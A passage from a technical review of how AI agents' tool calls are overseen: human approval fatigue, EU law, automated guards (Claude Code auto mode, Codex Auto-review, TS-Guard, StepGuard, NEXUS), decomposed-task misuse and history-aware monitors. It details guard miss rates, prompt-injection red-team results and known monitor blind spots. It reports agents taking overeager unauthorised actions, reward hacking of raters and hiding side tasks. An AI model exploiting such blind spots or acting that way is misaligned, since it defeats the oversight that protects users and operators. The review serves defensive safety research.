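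The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate models. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will produce more of them, which will further discourage scrutiny. This is reward hacking that exploits the human rater. A short optimisation horizon would not prevent it, just as it would not prevent flattery.

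These claims have uneven support. The lower refusal rate after 50 prompts fits the account of failing attention, though there is doubt about how Anthropic placed its planted commands. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from self-reports. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a potential risk and report no measured case of it.

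They divide their remedies between developers, who control what the user sees, and the organisations that deploy agents. Developers could:

- have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- require explicit verification before a consequential action, with alternatives to choose from instead of a single yes-or-no question
- specify which actions need no approval, so that prompts are reserved for decisions that need human judgement
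- collect a logical unit of work and show all its changes together.

Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also make sure reviewers do not personally benefit from approving the output, and drop productivity targets that discourage careful reading.

Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether the overseer catches them. A missed error could trigger a break or retraining for the overseer. Anthropic's experiment was essentially such a test, so the method is workable, at least in a study. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without improving their oversight.

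A reminder of danger may also lose its effect quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues included tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed its checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The groups were small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty.

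Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that a tired reviewer has to read them too, and that a fluent explanation can encourage the reviewer to trust a wrong action. They concede that people may dislike systems designed to make them think harder.

In auto mode, a second model replaces the person for most calls. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. This fits the proposal to reserve human attention for important decisions. But it assumes that people read rare prompts much more carefully than frequent ones. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, though they had far less at stake than an engineer changing a live system.

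### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able, as appropriate, to:

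- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The article does not require a person to approve every tool call. It sets a stricter rule only for certain biometric identification systems. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification made by these systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

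A permission prompt lets the user override the agent, but the evidence on approval raises doubts about whether the prompt alone would count as effective oversight. Knowing about the problem is unlikely to be enough, since participants in the laboratory study knew that the checks were incomplete and still left 43 of 71 hidden defects in place. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The organisation that uses the system largely controls contextual factors such as breaks, workloads and incentives.

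These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

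## Automated reviewers that check each tool call

A second model, called a step-level guard, can answer approval prompts in the user's place by reading each proposed tool call and deciding whether to let it run. Anthropic's guard stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than its 1,053 testers did. But almost every call in ordinary work is harmless, and if a guard blocks too many of them, users will go back to running their agents without checks.

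### What a guard takes into account

In the formula from Mou and colleagues, the guard's label depends on four inputs:

$$y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, \mathcal{T}).$$

- $a_t$ is the proposed action, such as deleting the event at 2 p.m. It also includes the reasoning the agent wrote before making the request.
- $H_t$, the history, can reveal that the agent never checked who owns the meeting, or that an event description contained planted instructions.
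- $u$ is the user's request. "Find a free hour" does not cover deleting a meeting, while "clear my afternoon" might.
- $\mathcal{T}$, the set of tool descriptions, may show that deleting an event also emails everyone invited to it.

The output $y_t$ is a label: safe, controversial or unsafe. Like MONA's overseer, the guard has to judge a step without seeing its outcome.

The same deletion can deserve different labels depending on the request and the history. A guard's designer also has to decide how much of the request and history to show the guard, since some of that information may mislead it.

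### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code runs most tool calls without sending them to a guard. According to Anthropic's March 2026 description, it allows calls that only read or search files, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo with version control. The guard reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Narrow standing permissions still apply, but Claude Code suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review.

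The guard is itself a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the March post. It first gives a one-word verdict on a call without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding.

Reasoning about every call would be slow and expensive, but quick verdicts alone would block too many harmless calls. The second look can reuse most of the computation from the first because only the final instruction changes between them.

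The guard's instructions tell it to judge a command by what it would do, however the agent has written it. Several commands joined together count as one action. The default policy has more than 20 blocking rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. It allows a few exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.

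The guard then checks whether the user consented to the action. The user's messages define what the agent may do, and anything the agent decided on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under these rules, "Can we fix this?" is a question and doesn't give the agent permission to act. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside the organisation, that the guard should refuse even when the user asks for them.

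### Why the guard does not read the agent's explanations

Anthropic gives its guard less information than the formula allows. The guard receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results of earlier calls.

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages because they could persuade the guard to make a bad decision. An agent that has wrongly concluded that the 2 p.m. meeting is its own to delete would give the guard the same argument that led it to that conclusion. Tool results are a risk because they can contain planted instructions. A guard that never reads the results cannot follow those instructions, and it usually doesn't need the results to judge an action. For example, if the agent tries to send a password file to an outside address, the guard can tell that the user's request doesn't cover this without knowing what prompted it.

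Anthropic also tested giving the guard different inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the guard worse on a set of overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the guard then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Because the guard does not see tool results, it cannot tell whether an agent that tries to cancel a job by number looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic later restored some of the missing context without relying on the agent's account of it. The guard now receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and Claude Code checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private.

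The agent still reads every tool result, so a separate probe scans each one first and attaches a warning to suspicious text. Planted instructions could cause harm only if the probe missed them, the agent followed them, and the guard classified the resulting call as safe and in line with the user's request.

Agents that delegate parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, need further checking. A subagent's instructions come from the first agent, but they would look like a user's request to a guard. Anthropic therefore runs the guard when the agent delegates, while the guard can still compare the assignment with what the user asked for. The guard runs again when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read has redirected it. This second check only adds a warning to the results.

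### What happens after a refusal

When a call is blocked, the task continues. The agent gets the refusal and the reason for it in place of the tool's response, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user. If no user is present, it stops the agent.

The agent needs to be able to continue because even rare false blocks add up over a long task. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a task with 200 harmless calls under review has about a 55% chance of at least one false block:

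$$1 - 0.996^{200} \approx 0.55.$$

The limits on refusals matter because each repeated attempt gives a guard another chance to miss a dangerous call. If a guard misses 17% of dangerous calls and its errors are independent, at least one of three such calls will get through about 43% of the time.

Mou and colleagues measured the benefit of letting an agent continue after a problem is detected. They put their guard model, TS-Guard, into two systems protecting a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material an agent reads. One system stopped the task when it detected a problem, while the other returned the guard's assessment to the agent and let it continue.

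| System | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.16% | 26.87% |
| Guard stops the task | 0.95% | 20.79% |
| Guard gives feedback | 1.16% | 42.78% |

The system that stopped tasks also had a separate filter for incoming text, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of feedback. Still, feedback doubled the number of completed tasks with almost no loss of protection.

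The content of the feedback mattered too. In another test, attacks succeeded 7% of the time when the agent received the guard's full analysis and 26% when it received only the safety label. An agent given only the label apparently remains influenced by the planted text more often.

### Error rates when dangerous calls are rare

Anthropic published the following error rates in March 2026. The last column is for the complete check, which blocks a call only if both reviews reject it.

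| Test set | Error counted | First look alone | Both looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions at the time or somebody had flagged it later, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

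Anthropic examined dangerous tool calls that the guard had allowed. In most of them, the guard detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. Changing the guard's instructions did not help enough to justify the side effects.

The false-positive rate looks tiny, but suppose that 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous. Using the 17% miss rate, the complete check would produce roughly these results:

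| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous calls | 8 | 2 |
| 9,990 harmless calls | 40 | 9,950 |

Only about one block in six would be correct. In general, if a share $q$ of calls is dangerous, the guard catches a share $r$ of those, and its false-positive rate is $f$, then the share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{qr}{qr + (1-q)f}.$$

If one call in 100 were dangerous instead of one in 1,000, about two-thirds of the same guard's blocks would be correct.

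In the example, the first look alone would catch about nine of the ten dangerous calls but block nearly 850 harmless ones. Adding the second look avoids about 800 of these false blocks but lets through about one more dangerous call.

The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a guard prevents. At Gusto, the company whose engineers had tired of permission prompts, about 10% of sessions contained at least one block. Anthropic calls this evidence that the guard is useful, but most of those blocks could have been false alarms.

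Error rates also depend on which calls the developer counts. Auto-review, the equivalent mode in OpenAI's Codex, lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network. A separate agent reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the sandbox keeps the same limits but a model answers the requests that would otherwise go to a person.

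Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the review process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which refuses seven. After these refusals, the agent finds a safer way in four cases and stops to ask the user in three.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of calls that users had approved. It therefore disagreed with users on 0.9% of reviewed calls, but only 0.07% of all actions. Anthropic does not say whether its 10,000 calls include those that skip the guard, so neither figure is directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%. User approval is also a weak standard of correctness because people approve nearly everything, so the reviewer may have been right in some of the disagreements.

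The Codex reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by three categories of prompt injection, and 90.2% when the test included further categories such as deleting data. Trębacz and colleagues attribute many of the additional misses to actions that were not very serious. They also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

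### Tests by outside groups

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week pilot with Anthropic in which it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the successful attacks, Anthropic changed the guard, and Apollo tested it again. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks.

That total includes attacks Anthropic had studied while making its changes. A separate set that Apollo withheld from Anthropic provides better evidence. In that set, the revised guard caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. However, Anthropic does not report how the changes affected false positives, so the guard could be missing fewer attacks simply because it is stricter. Neither company names the version tested. Anthropic cautions that the 7% does not apply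 to ordinary use, where few calls are designed to fool a guard.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes several problems that better detection alone would not solve. A guard can step in when an agent writes a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Stepping in early blocks work that might never have caused harm, while waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm. It is also hard to say what counts as informed consent during a task that runs for days, which was already the main difficulty in Anthropic's March results.

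Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a second outside test, comparing Claude Code with Codex. Trajectory Labs used the latest public versions as of 17 July 2026, Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic did not see them beforehand.

| Product and model | Automated review | No review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
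| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded, and they reflect the models' own resistance more than the guards' effectiveness. Without any review, the Claude models already resisted almost every attack, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. In Codex, Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Claude Code did better as a whole product, but the results do not show that its guard is better than OpenAI's.

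No attack succeeded in the 72 scenarios, but attacks could still work in up to about 4% of similar ones. Trajectory Labs also connected both products to a browser through its own software, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension.

Both products have changed since. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results were published, which could change the results. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) reports a further update on 5 August that gave models with strong hacking abilities safer default settings for automatic review. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November, Claude Code had reached version 2.1.322 and interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, except in a configuration for US health-privacy law. Both companies have also released newer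 models.

Tests run independently of Anthropic have found much higher failure rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a study from April 2026, used tasks that were deliberately unclear about how much the user had authorised. The miss rate was 81% across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review*. Many of the risky actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check by the guard, so the figure measures the whole permission system rather than the guard alone. The scenarios also focused on consent, the guard's known weakness, and the study predates the summer's changes.

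*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that a researcher named Rehberger reported in late August. The attacks succeeded in three or four of five runs. The samples were tiny, and the attacks were not among the 72 scenarios, but they show that a score of zero on a fixed test does not mean auto mode stops every attack.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is more favourable but less controlled. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions, so it does not give the rate of harm in either mode.

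### Teaching a guard to tell similar calls apart

Research groups have trained much smaller models specifically to judge tool calls. Their main difficulty is finding examples of dangerous calls, because real agents seldom make them.

To train TS-Guard, Mou and colleagues ran existing models through safety benchmarks and labelled the steps the models took, which gave 2,193 training steps. During training, TS-Guard predicts three things about each step: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call follows from an attack, and whether the call is safe. The reward starts at 1 and drops by a third for each wrong prediction. Training on all three gave better results than training on the safety label alone.

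The resulting guard, TS-Guard, raised far fewer false alarms than a general-purpose model. On steps from AgentDojo, GPT-4o flagged every unsafe call but also about 62% of the safe ones. TS-Guard flagged about 7% of the safe calls and missed about 11% of the unsafe ones. Planted text in the history led several of the other models to treat almost any call as an attack, even when the agent had ignored the text.

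*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by generating examples in matched groups. A program writes a series of steps that leads to one dangerous action. It then goes back to just before that action and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. Each group also includes a separate harmless task that uses the same tools.

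For the calendar agent, the dangerous version would delete a colleague's 2 p.m. meeting. One safe version would refuse to delete it, and the other would choose a different hour. In the harmless task, a user would ask the agent to delete one of the user's own meetings. Training on such a group keeps a guard from learning that deletion is always wrong, or that a suspicious history makes every later call unsafe.

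After initial training on 3,000 examples, StepGuard was still too strict, classifying 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that gave more weight to whichever type of case StepGuard misclassified more often, after which it classified 86.4% of unsafe cases and 78.4% of safe ones correctly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent protected by StepGuard completed 85.3% of AgentDojo tasks, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. With the weighting, task completion was 90.7%, and attack success was only slightly higher at 1.2%.

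AgentDoG-Step, which *AgentDoG2* (2026) introduced in November, adapts the same method for generating examples. The guard is also trained to identify where a risk came from, even when the agent has handled it safely, which helps it distinguish a dangerous situation from a dangerous response. On safe steps from AgentDojo, this addition raised its score from 94.7 to 96.2 out of 100 after the first stage of training.

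| Guard | Training data | Output | Selected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard, 7 billion parameters | 2,193 labelled steps from benchmark runs | Short analysis, two findings about the request and any attack, and a three-level safety label | 91.7% accuracy on AgentDojo steps |
| StepGuard, 4 billion | 3,000 synthetic examples for initial training | Safe or unsafe, the type of risk, and for unsafe cases the step and the reason | 95.7% accuracy on the same steps |
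| AgentDoG-Step, 0.8 to 9 billion | Synthetic steps in matched groups | Short analysis, safe or unsafe, the source of any risk, and for unsafe steps the type of failure and harm | 96.2% accuracy on the same steps for the 4-billion version |

AgentDoG-Step's advantage over StepGuard is larger on other material. The developers report worst-class recall, which is the share of safe steps a guard labels correctly or the share of unsafe steps it labels correctly, whichever is lower. A guard therefore cannot score well by blocking everything or nothing. Averaged over three test sets, the 4-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG-Step reached 94.0%, compared with 81.8% for StepGuard, 82.5% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 93.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Almost all of its lead over StepGuard comes from one set, where it scored 87.9% and StepGuard scored 52.4%. On the other two, the two guards were tied or within about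 one point of each other. The larger 9-billion-parameter version scored lower than the 4-billion one, at 90.2% overall.

One of these sets, StepShield, shows how the rarity of unsafe steps affects a reviewer's results. GPT-6.1-Sol correctly classified at least 84.9% of the steps in each class, safe and unsafe. But its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe steps caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 35.5%. These figures imply that nearly four in five of its alarms were false. The 4-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG-Step scored 86.9%, which implies that slightly under a quarter of its alarms were false.

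Guards trained for agents are not always more accurate than older text filters. Zheng and colleagues found that when the harm lay in the user's own request, LlamaGuard3, an older filter for harmful text, was 82.2% accurate, compared with 73.8% for StepGuard. But LlamaGuard3 caught few of the dangerous calls on AgentDojo, where the user's request is innocent and the danger comes from planted text.

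Tests with live agents show a similar split. On average across AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, StepGuard cut successful prompt injections by 77.3% and lowered the share of user tasks completed by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, which contains harmful requests and harmless counterparts, StepGuard reduced a score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of the harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

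### Asking for confirmation or a revision

A guard that can only allow or block calls has no middle option for doubtful ones. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also ask the user to confirm or send the plan back to the agent for revision. The system reviews a structured plan of one or more calls without using a language model. It relies on nine fixed rules, an inspection of the calls' arguments for things like passwords and suspicious addresses, and a small statistical model trained on 300 synthetic plans.

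The rules and the inspection assign each problem a severity. The statistical model estimates the overall risk, $\rho$, from nine simple features such as the number of steps and whether any is irreversible. NEXUS then takes the first action in this list that applies:

1. Block the plan if it has two or more critical problems.
2. If it has exactly one critical problem, block it when $\rho$ is at least 0.75 and otherwise ask the user.
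3. Ask the user if there is a problem of high severity.
4. Return the plan for revision if there is a problem of medium severity.
5. Ask the user if $\rho$ is at least 0.70, even though no rule applies.
6. Allow the plan.

For example, a reviewer would send a plan to delete every file matching a broad pattern back to the agent, which could then name the files it meant to delete.

On 128 synthetic plans, the risk estimate helped NEXUS choose among its four possible responses. NEXUS chose correctly for 64.1% of plans, compared with 36.7% for the rules alone. The whole improvement came from 35 plans that NEXUS correctly blocked and the rules alone would have sent to the user. The estimate did not help NEXUS detect danger, since the rules alone separated safe from unsafe plans equally well.

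The researchers also wrote 200 harder plans that avoided the vocabulary of the rules. NEXUS never chose revision, although 40 of the plans called for it. It sent 25 of those to the user and allowed the other 15. The paper reports that 43.5% of NEXUS's responses were correct, although its own breakdown adds up to 48.5%. GPT-4o chose correctly for 55.5% of the plans, so the task is hard for a large model too. GPT-4o took about 1.2 seconds per plan, while NEXUS took about 0.2 milliseconds.

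NEXUS could barely distinguish harmful plans from harmless ones on AgentHarm when researchers gave it the list of tools but not the user's request. Many of the benchmark's paired tasks use the same tools. Half of the plans in the test were harmful, and only 50.8% of the plans NEXUS flagged were harmful. Anthropic had the same problem when it gave its guard only the tool calls.

Asking for confirmation also brings back the weaknesses of human approval. In the harder test, NEXUS sent 35 of the 71 plans it should have blocked to the user, and those plans would be stopped only if the user read the prompt and refused.

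## Harm spread over many tool calls

A user who wants to fill a colleague's week with false bookings can ask a calendar agent for one meeting at a time. Each request looks legitimate, so a guard that checks only the proposed call has no basis for blocking it, even though the bookings together are harmful.

### Why closer review of one call does not help

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give formal definitions of both kinds of harm. A trajectory contains direct harm if the content $c_i$ of a single message is enough to bring about some harmful aim $h$:

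$$c_i \models h \quad \text{for some } i.$$

In a decomposed task, the user splits the aim into requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that achieve it together but not separately:

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i.$$

A reviewer who sees only the latest message would then put the probability of harm close to zero, even though it can approach one given that message and everything before it.

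Reading each call more carefully cannot close that gap. If honest users make exactly the same request as a harmful user, a reviewer who sees only that request cannot tell them apart, so blocking a share $b$ of the harmful user's requests means blocking the same share of the honest ones. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that, for language model services in general, a better classifier cannot resolve this ambiguity because it lies in the request itself.

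The reviewer does get several chances, because blocking one necessary part spoils the whole. If it decides independently on each of $k$ parts, it stops the task with probability

$$1 - (1-b)^k.$$

If each harmful task is split into seven requests, refusing 1% of such requests would stop about 7% of the harmful tasks. Stopping half of the tasks would mean refusing 9.4% of the honest requests, and stopping 90% would mean refusing 28%. Even these figures assume that the user gives up after one refusal.

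A step-level guard's miss rate on dangerous calls is a poor predictor of how well it handles decomposed tasks, because no call in those tasks is dangerous by itself.

### A short horizon and someone else's plan

Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for multi-step reward hacks. None of their experiments involves a harmful user or planted instructions, so any conclusion about how a short horizon affects those cases is an inference from the method's stated scope.

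An agent needs no foresight to carry out a task when the user plans it and hands it over one step at a time. An agent trained with a horizon of 1 has learned to take steps that an overseer would approve of, such as booking a meeting the user asked for. Under Theorem 3.1, the agent has no incentive to influence later states, but the user does, and can influence them through an agent that follows instructions. Planted text has the same effect when it contains instructions for the agent's next step.

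The approval score could help even where the short planning horizon does not. An overseer who sees that the agent has already filled 30 hours of one colleague's week can give the next booking a low score, and the agent may learn to refuse such bookings. This would work because the overseer can see the history, and a developer could use the same score in ordinary training. The overseer would also have to judge how much each step helps with the rest of the task, even though the user has not revealed what the rest is.

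### What changes when the reviewer sees the history

Many reviewers, including Claude Code's guard, already see part of the history. A reviewer can use that history to judge either the latest action or the whole series. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, published in October 2026, compares these approaches.

The benchmark has about 6,200 trajectories. Its decomposed tasks come from an earlier collection of requests that people had checked. It has 582 harmful tasks, each with three to 13 parts (median seven), and 583 harmless counterparts. Another 582 trajectories place harmless requests between the harmful ones. The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's side of each conversation and simulated the tools. A separate set of 2,828 trajectories contains prompt injections. The agent follows the planted instruction in about two-thirds of these and ignores it in the rest, which count as harmless.

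Each monitor was allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless trajectories. The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. An alarm is "in time" if it falls within a window explained below, and each column uses the threshold that gives its best result.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposed: flagged | Decomposed: in time | Injection: flagged | Injection: in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
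| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The whole history, judging the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% | Over budget | Over budget |
| The whole history, judging the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotations that another model picks from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

A monitor that read one message at a time missed about 22% of decomposed tasks, and letting it see the history cut that to between 4% and 7%. The 78% it caught without the history is more surprising, because by definition no single request achieves the aim. But in many of these trajectories, the agent does something openly harmful several requests before the end. These tasks are therefore easier to spot than a perfectly disguised one, and the 78% is weak evidence of how well such a monitor would catch a series like the false bookings, in which every piece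 is ordinary.

The monitor that judged the tasks together could not distinguish an agent that obeyed a prompt injection from one that ignored it, and its false-positive rate never fell below 63%. Mou and colleagues had found the same weakness in several guards. When the monitor instead judged the agent's action in light of the same history, it flagged nearly every successful injection and lost only about one percentage point on decomposed tasks. This suggests that monitors should judge the next action, using the whole history as evidence.

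However, giving a monitor more history does not guarantee a better judgement. Pramod and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several code submissions. Monitors that were just given more history missed the side task, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

Allowing a 10% false-positive rate is also generous. If one trajectory in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor that caught 94.3% of the harmful ones and flagged 10% of the others would raise more than 100 false alarms for each correct one. This might be tolerable if an alarm only triggered a second check that uses more compute, as in Claude Code's two-stage guard, but not if it ended the user's session.

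Rereading costs money too. A monitor that reads each of $N$ equally long messages once reads $N$ message lengths in total. One that rereads everything so far at every message reads

$$1 + 2 + \dots + N = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}.$$

A monitor that rereads the whole transcript at every message processes 20,100 message lengths over 200 messages, compared with 200 if it reads each message once. Pramod and colleagues say the difference is usually smaller in practice, partly because a monitor doesn't have to run at every message.

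### Alarms that come too early or too late

Most earlier tests gave a monitor credit for an alarm anywhere in a harmful trajectory. Pramod and colleagues instead define a harm window,

$$W = [E, O_{\text{exec}}].$$

The window opens at $E$, when the agent first commits to doing anything harmful, and closes at $O_{\text{exec}}$, the tool call that carries out the overall aim. In the calendar example, the window might open when the agent agrees to invent a meeting and close when it requests the booking that fills the last free hour. An alarm on that final request still counts as in time, because a run-time monitor can stop a call before it executes. The median window is ten messages long for decomposed tasks and two for injections.

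A late alarm may help an investigation, but it cannot undo a data leak or unsend a message. Raising the alarm earlier means interrupting someone on little evidence, when the user may have an honest purpose or the agent may be about to refuse.

On decomposed tasks, the monitors fall short in the "in time" column almost entirely because they raise alarms too early. Many of these alarms came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm, although 20 of the 21 that the researchers inspected came after some harmful content. The monitor that judged the tasks together often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent agreed to it. When the researchers accepted alarms up to four messages early, the scores of the five monitors they tested this way rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

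The benchmark scores an alarm that comes too early the same as no alarm at all, even though an early alarm still stops a harmful task. The low scores on timing therefore do not mean that most of the harm got through. The benchmark also gives full credit for an alarm at the very end of the window, when 29 of 30 false bookings may already be in the colleague's calendar. A developer who cares about gradual damage would want to know where in the window the alarms fall.

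Pramod and colleagues tested whether monitors respond to what the agent does or to how bad the conversation sounds by changing copies of the harmful trajectories so that the agent refuses. When the agent refused at what would have been its first harmful action, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies with most of the models tested. The researchers count these flags as false positives, which makes sense for a monitor meant to block actions, since there was nothing left to block. But a refused request is useful evidence for a company trying to identify users who keep looking for a way to do harm.

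The timing figures are uncertain. Language models chose the start of each window for the decomposed tasks, and when two models labelled the same 40 trajectories, they picked the same message only 67.5% of the time. The researchers also chose thresholds using the test data. Fixing the thresholds in advance lowered Gemma's timing score on decomposed tasks by about 12 percentage points on average. The main test also did not include users who adapt to the monitor.

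### Feeding the history into the next action

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes ReDiR, a system that influences what the agent proposes, whereas a monitor reads the trajectory and judges the proposal afterwards. Before each action, an encoder reads the whole trajectory and compresses the evidence of risk into eight vectors. ReDiR adds these to the agent's input, and the agent then writes its next action as usual. The encoder is the agent's own model with a small set of extra parameters, so there is no second model to run.

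The training uses the fact that a model often refuses a harmful task when it is stated openly but carries it out when it is split into pieces. The researchers gave the same model two versions of each task: the original conversation, up to the user's last request, and one that stated the aim outright. They kept the safe responses to the open version and trained the encoder to produce them from the original conversation. The training also penalised any change in the model's behaviour on harmless tasks.

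Dai and colleagues trained ReDiR on 55 tasks that used file-system tools, then tested it on 295 tasks with eight other sets of tools. The table shows how often the agent achieved the harmful aim. MAGE, the strongest alternative in these tests, keeps a running safety memory and uses a separate model to judge each pending action.

| Agent's model | No defence | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
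| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

Across all 365 tasks, which include the 55 used in training, attacks succeeded 48% to 66% of the time without a defence, 20% to 34% with MAGE and 0% to 8% with ReDiR. The similar results on unfamiliar tools are good evidence that ReDiR learned something more general than a list of suspicious file operations.

Attacks could also succeed less often because the agent broke down, so the researchers counted how often it deliberately stopped before doing the harm. With ReDiR, it did so in 83% to 99% of the 365 tasks. The agent refused none of 50 harmless tasks with ReDiR, compared with five with MAGE. With only 50 tasks, ReDiR's true rate of unnecessary refusals could still plausibly be as high as about 6%.

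ReDiR was much weaker against prompt injection. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of attacks on the Qwen agent from 20.7% to 13.1%, while MAGE reduced it to 1.2%. However, the agent completed only 69.1% of ordinary tasks with MAGE, compared with 88.7% with ReDiR. ReDiR's training may explain this weakness against prompt injection, because it was trained to recognise a harmful aim spread over the user's own requests, whereas in a prompt injection the user's request is harmless.

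Each action by the Qwen agent took 12.7 seconds on average with ReDiR, up from 10.2 without it, though harmful tasks ended sooner because the agent stopped early. ReDiR's main practical restriction is that it needs access to the agent model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model from another developer could not install it. ReDiR also produces no separate verdict, so a company that wants a record of suspicious trajectories would still need a monitor.

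### Reading a model's internal states

*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) presents TACIT, a monitor separate from the agent. TACIT gives the agent's trajectory to a language model and judges it from that model's internal activations before the model writes anything, instead of having a guard write out a label. The model need not be the one that runs the agent, so TACIT can also monitor agents built on closed models.

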